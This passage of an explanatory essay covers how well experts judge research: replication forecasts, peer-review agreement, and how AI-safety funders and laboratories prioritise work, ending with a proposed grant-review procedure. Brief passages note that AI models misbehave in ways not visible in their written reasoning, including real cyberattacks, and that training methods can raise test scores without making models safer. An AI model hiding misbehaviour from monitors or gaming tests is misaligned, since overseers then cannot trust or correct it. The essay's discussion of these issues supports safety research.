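Bansal and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. The other two strong models also improved, but the two weakest did not. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' system was right 77% of the time when trained to answer directly and 48% when trained to write out reasons first. Mule and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 77% to 71%.

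The training material probably explains most of the difference. Wen's team used examples written by a model that scored near chance at the task to teach the system to reason, so it learned from poor arguments. Reflection helps doctors only when they know enough medicine to use it, and the strongest models' gains fit this pattern.

### Will a published result hold up?

Scientists are better at predicting whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that another team will get the same result when it repeats the study. Researchers collect these forecasts by survey or through prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The price of a contract serves as the forecast probability of replication.

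Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects in the social and behavioural sciences. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* reports that the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings (73%) and the surveys about 68 of 103 (66%), counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

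A much larger American programme published its results in 2026. People's forecasts, collected in two ways, were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. These figures use whichever scoring method gave the best result, so they slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy. In the same programme, Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that 151 of 274 claims replicated. Someone who always predicted success would therefore have been right about 55% of the time, and the forecasters clearly did better than that.

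Markets are slower and more elaborate than surveys, but they do not seem to add much. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* found a correlation of 0.90 between survey answers and market prices. The correlation was 0.94 in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, where people forecast replication rates for whole fields.

These forecasters can see the original result, which gives them an advantage over someone choosing a new project. A small sample or a surprising effect that barely reached statistical significance is a valid warning sign. Even so, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that running a replication is much more informative than predicting its outcome.

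As a group, economists can also predict the results of some new experiments fairly well. In a study Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published in 2018, 208 academics forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Academics with more citations or a higher rank did no better, so a funder who wants accurate forecasts would gain more by averaging several than by finding the most eminent forecaster.

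### When reviewers disagree

Journals, conferences and funders rely on expert reviewers, who often disagree. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees disagreed on acceptance for 25.9% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

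Because most papers are rejected, two committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5%. At the same acceptance rate, a disagreement rate of 23% means that each committee rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts, or 11.5% of all papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that decisions would become still more arbitrary if the conference accepted fewer papers.

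Wen and colleagues describe similar agreement among their specialists, who individually matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time. But that majority includes each specialist's own vote. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, so the specialists agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Reviewers may agree even less about grant proposals. When Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, they found no agreement between reviewers who rated the same application. The institutes had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were distinguishing only among good proposals.

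In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 alignment research proposals written by an AI system, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussing their scores in pairs, researchers agreed with those outside their pair 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. In those cases, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, agreement was 68%.

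The discussions showed that the researchers disagreed for several reasons. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, they made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, so both could be right by their own standards.

### Agreement is not accuracy

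Low agreement between reviewers is a sign of noise, which limits how accurate a single reviewer can be. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, neither reviewer's scores can be expected to correlate above √r with the true quality of the research. With r = 0.25, the limit is 0.5. Averaging four reviewers' scores raises it to 0.76.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because reviewers may share a bias, such as a preference for complicated mathematics. Finding out whether reviewers are accurate requires comparing their scores with what happened later.

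In 2021, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to that conference with the papers' later citations. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones.

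Danielle Li and Leila Agha found more skill among reviewers in a 2015 study of more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations. But Ferric Fang and colleagues found that, among the best-scoring fifth of applications, scores poorly predicted which grants would be more productive.

Citations are a doubtful measure of success. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) measured research taste by predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but suspected that this was a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI models can anticipate what a research community will study next, and warns that a good match does not imply good research. Researchers across a whole field can pursue the same dead end and cite one another's papers. For AI safety, the outcome that matters most is whether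 the research makes later systems safer, and nobody can yet score a proposal on that.

### One success in ten

Some funders expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few will succeed spectacularly. They could object that average accuracy is the wrong standard for them. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine produce nothing, and the tenth produces research worth $30 million. The funder comes out $20 million ahead, even though a critic who predicted that every grant would fail would have been right nine times out of ten.

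The objection is correct about counting right and wrong answers, but probability forecasts handle rare successes better. If the critic had given each grant a 1% chance, his Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale would be 0.098. Someone who gave each grant a 10% chance would score 0.090. A funder with some foresight who gave the winner 40% and the others 7% each would score 0.040. The score doesn't measure the size of the payoff, so the funder should also compare the total value of its grants with what another way of choosing would have produced.

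One large success is poor evidence of taste. Suppose a funder chose ten grants from 100 applications, five of which would have become large successes. Choosing ten at random would include at least one of the five 42% of the time. If the funder's true success rate is 10%, twice that of a lottery, it would need about 185 grants to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 20 grants a year, that would take about nine years, plus the time the last projects take to succeed or fail.

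The evidence from peer review is also discouraging for this strategy, because finding rare successes requires separating the best proposals from the merely good ones, and that is where the NeurIPS and health research scores did worst. Kanke's AI judges had a related weakness, in that the experiments they ranked first went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way less often than randomly picked ones did.

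Averaging scores can add to this caution. If four reviewers give one proposal 7, 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10, 3 and 3, the first has the higher average. A funder looking for exceptional results might still prefer the second, reasoning that unusual ideas divide people. This works only if the enthusiastic reviewers are right often enough to make up for the failures. To find out, the funder would have to keep each reviewer's scores and compare them with the results.

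## How do alignment organisations choose research, and what does the evidence advise?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Nobody can yet measure how much a project has contributed to that goal, so funders and laboratories have to judge which projects are worth doing. Some collect quick ratings from specialists, some revise a list until a large group accepts it, and some leave the choice to a few people who write down their reasons.

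### Quick ratings of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical safety research into 105 areas in *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked 515 researchers to rate the areas, but only 53 did. Respondents chose the fields they knew, read a short description of each area and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team averaged each area's ratings for the two statements, then multiplied the averages to get a score out of 25.

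This is a quick judgment with some structure. Respondents rated the two factors separately and in private, and a formula combined the ratings. But the team received only 546 assessments, about five for each area.

Research on forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, all at 5, and four rated its tractability, at an average of 4.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, it would have fallen to a tie for fourth. Research on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured came sixth, at 18.59. Sixteen people rated it and agreed closely, so a funder has better evidence for the area in sixth place than for the one in first.

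### How two votes can reverse a ranking

Suppose three people rate two areas, and each area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. Area A averages 4 for importance and 3 for tractability, so it scores 12. Area B averages 5 and 2, so it scores 10. If one person had given A's tractability a 2 instead of a 3, and one had given B's a 3 instead of a 2, A would score 4 × 2.67 = 10.7 and B would score 5 × 2.33 = 11.7, which would put B ahead.

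Such changes are likely even when people disagree only mildly. Suppose everyone rates B's importance 5, but each of the other ratings is equally likely to be one point too low, right or one point too high. With three raters, B comes out ahead of A 27% of the time. It would take about 23 raters to bring that down to 5%. The ratings in this example vary less than the real ones did in any of the ten areas O'Brien and colleagues list as most disputed.

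The ranking can be wrong even when everybody agrees, because the scale measures agreement rather than amounts. A specialist could give 5 for importance both to an area that would halve the risk and to one that would nearly eliminate it. Suppose solving A's problems would cut the risk by 10%, and $10 million has a 30% chance of solving them, so the expected reduction is 3%. For B, the figures are 60% and 10%, so the expected reduction is 6%. Specialists might reasonably turn these beliefs into ratings of 4 and 3 for A and 5 and 2 for B. The formula would then rank A above B, although A's expected reduction is half as large.

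Different people also rated different areas. If evaluation specialists tend to give 4s where security specialists would give 3s, equally promising areas will score 16 in evaluation and 9 in security. O'Brien and colleagues could have reduced this problem by asking everyone to rate the same few areas, which would have shown who rated generously. They also could not check whether respondents favoured their own research, because the survey was anonymous.

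Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which the team finds encouraging. But respondents assessed about ten areas each on average, in fields they had chosen themselves, so most would probably like at least one.

### Areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area of privacy, fairness, accountability and ethics, as well as tests of whether AI can do AI research. A funder who reads only the ranking could take their absence as a sign that experts found them unpromising. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions not on the list.

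The ratings also depend on the budget in the question. Respondents gave access control, which limits who can use or alter a model, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They were judging what $10 million could achieve in two years. A government that could spend $200 million over ten years would need new tractability ratings. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for several security problems of this kind.

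### A consensus without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from discussion instead of ratings. A committee of eight experts drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier lists to draft a list of research topics, then sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore that April. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the organisers revised the text several times in response to written and spoken comments. The final version groups the topics into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

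The participants included staff from competing AI companies and from universities in China and the United States, so their broad agreement on a list is useful for international cooperation. But the list doesn't rank its topics, so it can't help a funder choose between them. It is also meant to record broad consensus, so it is unlikely to include an idea that a few specialists strongly favour but everyone else doubts.

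The participants could comment on a finished draft and ask for changes, but the committee had already suggested what the answer should look like. If the organisers had first asked each participant to privately name the ten most important topics, they would have learned how much the participants agreed before anyone saw the draft.

### Ranking the dangers

A funder could start from the risks and look for research that reduces the worst ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks, recruiting 272 experts who answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This took far more work than the ratings of research areas, and between 34 and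 163 experts judged each risk.

MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the five most severe risks as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Their average scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

The experts' probabilities are also hard to believe when added together. Assuming organisations and governments take no extra measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the other six at least 5%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The chances add up to at least 2.1, so anyone who accepts them all should expect at least two of the risks to cause a catastrophe by then. One disaster could count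 under several risks, which would make the figures less alarming. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

The study also included a quicker question, in which everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and were also among the most severe risks in the detailed ratings. But relying too heavily on AI came eighth among the quick choices and twentieth for severity. We can't tell from this whether the quick answers were worse, because no outcomes are available to score either list. The comparison is also uneven, since experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about, while everyone made their quick choices from the full list.

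Funders can't decide what to pay for based on severity alone, because research may do little to reduce a severe risk. The experts also estimated how much practical, affordable measures would lower each risk. With such measures, their estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to release AI, fell from about 17% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, and they didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

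The two rankings are most useful together. The panel put centralised power among the five most severe risks, but research on limiting it was one of the 29 areas that O'Brien's team left out of their ranking. A funder who noticed this could ask specialists in that subject instead of treating the omission as a low score.

### Grant forecasts made in seconds

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research. Its staff investigate each possible grant and write up the case for it, along with their doubts. They can also add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the group will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) checked these predictions across all the organisation's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

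The average Brier score was 0.217 on the 0-to-1 scale, where answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Staff were fairly well calibrated, except when they were more than 90% sure an event would happen. Only slightly more than half of those events happened, but there were just eight of them.

The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

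About half of the events happened, so uncertainty was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Prieto puts discrimination, which he calls resolution, at 0.037. Since the score was 0.217, calibration error was about 0.217 − 0.25 + 0.037 = 0.004, and perfect calibration would have improved the score by only that much. Staff could improve it much more only by getting better at telling which grants would reach their milestones.

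Prieto reports that staff made most of the forecasts "in seconds or minutes" and suspects that better discrimination would take much more time. That is plausible, because a forecaster needs information about a particular group to tell it apart from others. However, nobody tested this by randomly assigning some forecasts an hour of research. Prieto also doubts that the extra work would be worthwhile for staff with many other duties.

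These predictions are easier to make than a judgment of whether a grant will reduce the risk from AI. Some are about hiring, and others depend on the forecaster's own decisions, such as whether the funder will want to renew the grant. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and might have scored unclear cases in her own favour. Staff had also not yet scored many of the predictions that were due, often because they were waiting to see whether to renew the grant.

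A similar check at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly funds health programmes, found a different problem. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that GiveWell's researchers had results for 198 of 660 forecasts. Their probabilities were slightly too extreme, and they were often too optimistic about how soon things would happen. They had given a water programme a 60% chance of reaching a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but could not score that forecast because they had too little new data by then to update their estimate. GiveWell now reviews all its forecasts every year and is training its researchers to write better ones.

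### Letting each judge direct some of the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety groups, combines private valuations with discussion. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, advisers called recommenders state how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, then adjust their valuations after talking to one another. The funders decide how far to rely on each recommender.

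For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for a small laboratory at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at only 4, because the laboratory can't hire any faster. She values $200,000 for another group at 6 points per dollar throughout. If she has $200,000 to assign, she gives half to each. A single rating for each group would not have shown that the laboratory's second $100,000 was worth less than the other group's first.

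Each recommender influences part of the money, so one who loves an unusual proposal can get it funded even if the others dislike it. Averaging their scores would probably reject such a proposal. The method also makes a single recommender's mistakes matter more, so the fund would benefit from comparing the value each recommender assigned to the groups with what those groups later achieved.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made its broadest choice, which problems to prioritise, before it saw any proposals. When it launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, it published an agenda of problems and invited researchers in fields such as computer science, economics and cognitive science to apply for funding to work on them. Reviewers can pick the best applications, but they can't choose work on a problem missing from the agenda unless someone proposes it anyway.

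### How many times better is one grant than another?

Funders could avoid the trouble with agreement scales by asking for ratios. If a reviewer thinks grant A is three times as valuable as grant B, and B four times as valuable as grant C, she should think A is 12 times as valuable as C. If she says five times when asked directly, at least one of her answers is wrong. A funder can detect the inconsistency without waiting years for results.

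In 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere had six researchers from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, each spend an hour or two comparing the value of 15 pieces of research. Their estimates differed widely, and the same person's answers also varied when Sempere posed similar comparisons in different ways. He later had six researchers compare the nine largest AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. He thought the method could be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but for important decisions he recommended slower approaches, such as modelling how each grant would lead to its benefits.

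Six people are too few to show how inconsistent funders are in general. But if a reviewer's ratios change with the order of the questions, the funder shouldn't base a large grant on a single ratio. Averaging several of the reviewer's answers would remove some of this noise.

### Laboratories that chose faster feedback

AI companies often choose safety research by written argument. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to fully understand how AI models work. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't catch misbehaviour just by reading what a model writes. The team also needs to investigate cases where models have already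 misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems.

Others can check these reasons, so the decision is easier to criticise than one based on a feeling that a topic is exciting. The shorter timescale also gives researchers more chances to learn whether their choices tend to work.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because interpretability researchers read one another's work and face many of the same difficulties.

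### A procedure for twenty proposals

Suppose a funder has $1 million, four reviewers and twenty proposals that each ask for $200,000, so it can support five. The steps below apply the findings on expert judgment from medicine, hiring, forecasting and peer review.

1. Before anyone reads a proposal, the reviewers agree on three questions. How valuable would the project be if it succeeded, compared with a well-known past project worth 10 points? What is the chance that it will succeed, by a stated test and date? What is the chance that it would not happen without this grant? Asking for amounts avoids the problem with agreement scales, and a clear test of success matters because small changes in wording moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades.
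2. Each reviewer answers privately for all twenty proposals. She answers the first question for every proposal before starting on the second, so that an exciting goal is less likely to inflate her estimate of the chance of success. The Israeli army's interviews worked better when interviewers rated traits separately. Having everyone rate everything also prevents one generous reviewer from favouring the proposals she happens to read.
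3. An assistant takes the median of the four values, since one reviewer may give an enormous number, and the average of each set of probabilities. He multiplies the three results to get a score. People are usually worse than a formula at this step.
4. The reviewers discuss only those proposals near the cut-off on which they disagree. They start with whether everyone has understood the proposal, because misreadings explained some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues studied. Then each reviewer privately revises her answers.
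5. Only now does each reviewer give an overall rating. Kahneman found that such a rating was as accurate as the sum of the separate ones when interviewers made it last. The funder uses it to choose between proposals with similar scores. A reviewer who wants to overrule a clear difference has to write down why.
6. For each grant, the reviewers record two more forecasts about milestones, with dates. They name someone else to score them, since Prieto's colleagues usually scored their own.
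7. When the dates arrive, that person scores the forecasts. The funder keeps every reviewer's original answers, including those for rejected proposals, and looks up what became of any that found money elsewhere.

To see how the fourth step can matter, suppose a team wants to build a test for hidden abilities in AI models. The reviewers value success at 20 points and give the project an 80% chance of needing this grant. They estimate its chance of success at 60%, 55%, 50% and 10%, an average of about 44%. The score is 20 × 0.8 × 0.4375 = 7.0, just below the cut-off. In the discussion, the fourth reviewer explains that the team would need access to a company's private model, but a colleague points out that the team plans to use a public one. The fourth reviewer raises her estimate to 45%, which brings the average to 52.5% and the score to 8.4. Without the private ratings, the reviewers might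 not have noticed that one of them had misread the plan.

Discussion won't always help this much. Baig's researchers often disagreed because their predictions or priorities differed, so the reviewers should expect to leave some disagreements unresolved.

The last two steps provide little information at first. A reviewer who makes three forecasts for each of five grants gets only 15 results per round, too few to tell skill from luck, but would have 90 after six rounds. The funder can spot simple faults sooner, such as always expecting milestones six months too early. Precise wording also lets the funder check forecasts years later, when the people who made them may have left. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts about events at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge.

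Good evidence supports some of these steps, but nobody seems to have tested them all together on research grants. A large funder could run that test by randomly assigning half of its proposals to this procedure and half to its usual meeting, then having outsiders rate the finished projects without knowing which method had selected them.

### When a quick judgment is enough

The procedure makes no sense for a choice that is cheap, easy to reverse and quick to test. If a researcher has twenty ideas for experiments and each costs $50 to run overnight, she can try all of them for $1,000. Asking four colleagues to spend a day ranking them would cost more. A quick judgment about which to run first is good enough, because she can correct it once she has the results.

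Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how far testing can replace choosing methods carefully. They had AI systems work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception. Each system repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it and checked the results on public tests. The systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the systems from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

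This suggests that an expert's first choice matters less when a test can quickly reject bad ideas. It doesn't show that the AI systems had better research taste, since they could learn from many trials. But the tests have to measure the right thing, because a method can raise a score without making a model safer. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the methods also worked in longer conversations and on a test the systems had not trained for.

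Funders can also use quick judgments to remove weak applications. Reviewers at the NeurIPS conference were better at spotting poor papers than at spotting the best ones. If a funder receives 100 applications, two people could read each for five minutes and reject it only if both thought it hopeless. This would take them under 17 hours in total, and the funder could then use the slower procedure only for proposals that might deserve the money.

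Some decisions take little effort but are hard to reverse. A researcher can take a minute to publish a method for getting around an AI system's safeguards, but she can't withdraw it once others have copied it. She should ask for a second opinion before publishing, even if the paper took little work to write.

### What the procedure costs

The four reviewers would need about 27 hours to rate the proposals privately, at 20 minutes each. Discussing six proposals for 15 minutes each would add six hours, and the overall ratings and forecasts about three more. At $100 an hour, the 36 hours would cost $3,600, or 0.36% of the money the funder is giving away, and a small improvement in its choices would repay that. The same work would cost 36% of a $10,000 budget, so a single well-informed person should probably decide on grants that small. The funder should also count applicants' time, since twenty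 teams each spending an extra day on forms would use far more hours than the reviewers.

The procedure could also filter out unusual ideas. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that curiosity-driven scientists often make the most important discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their work would change the world. Asking for a stated test of success would put such people at a disadvantage. But famous successes are a biased sample, because most of the curious people who found nothing are forgotten. These examples show that a funder could miss a great discovery, but we can't use them to estimate how often that would happen.

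One safeguard is to reserve one of the five grants for a proposal that a single reviewer strongly supports, whatever the others think. That reviewer would write down what she expects the work to produce, even if she can't say when. Over the years, the funder could compare these grants with the others and decide whether to reserve more money or less.

A score of 8.4 looks more exact than it is. The funder can test a ranking by removing each reviewer in turn and recalculating the scores. If removing one reviewer makes two proposals change places, the funder should treat them as tied and break the tie with the overall ratings or a lottery. A lottery among tied proposals sacrifices little expected value and gives the funder a fair comparison between similar projects that it did and did not support.
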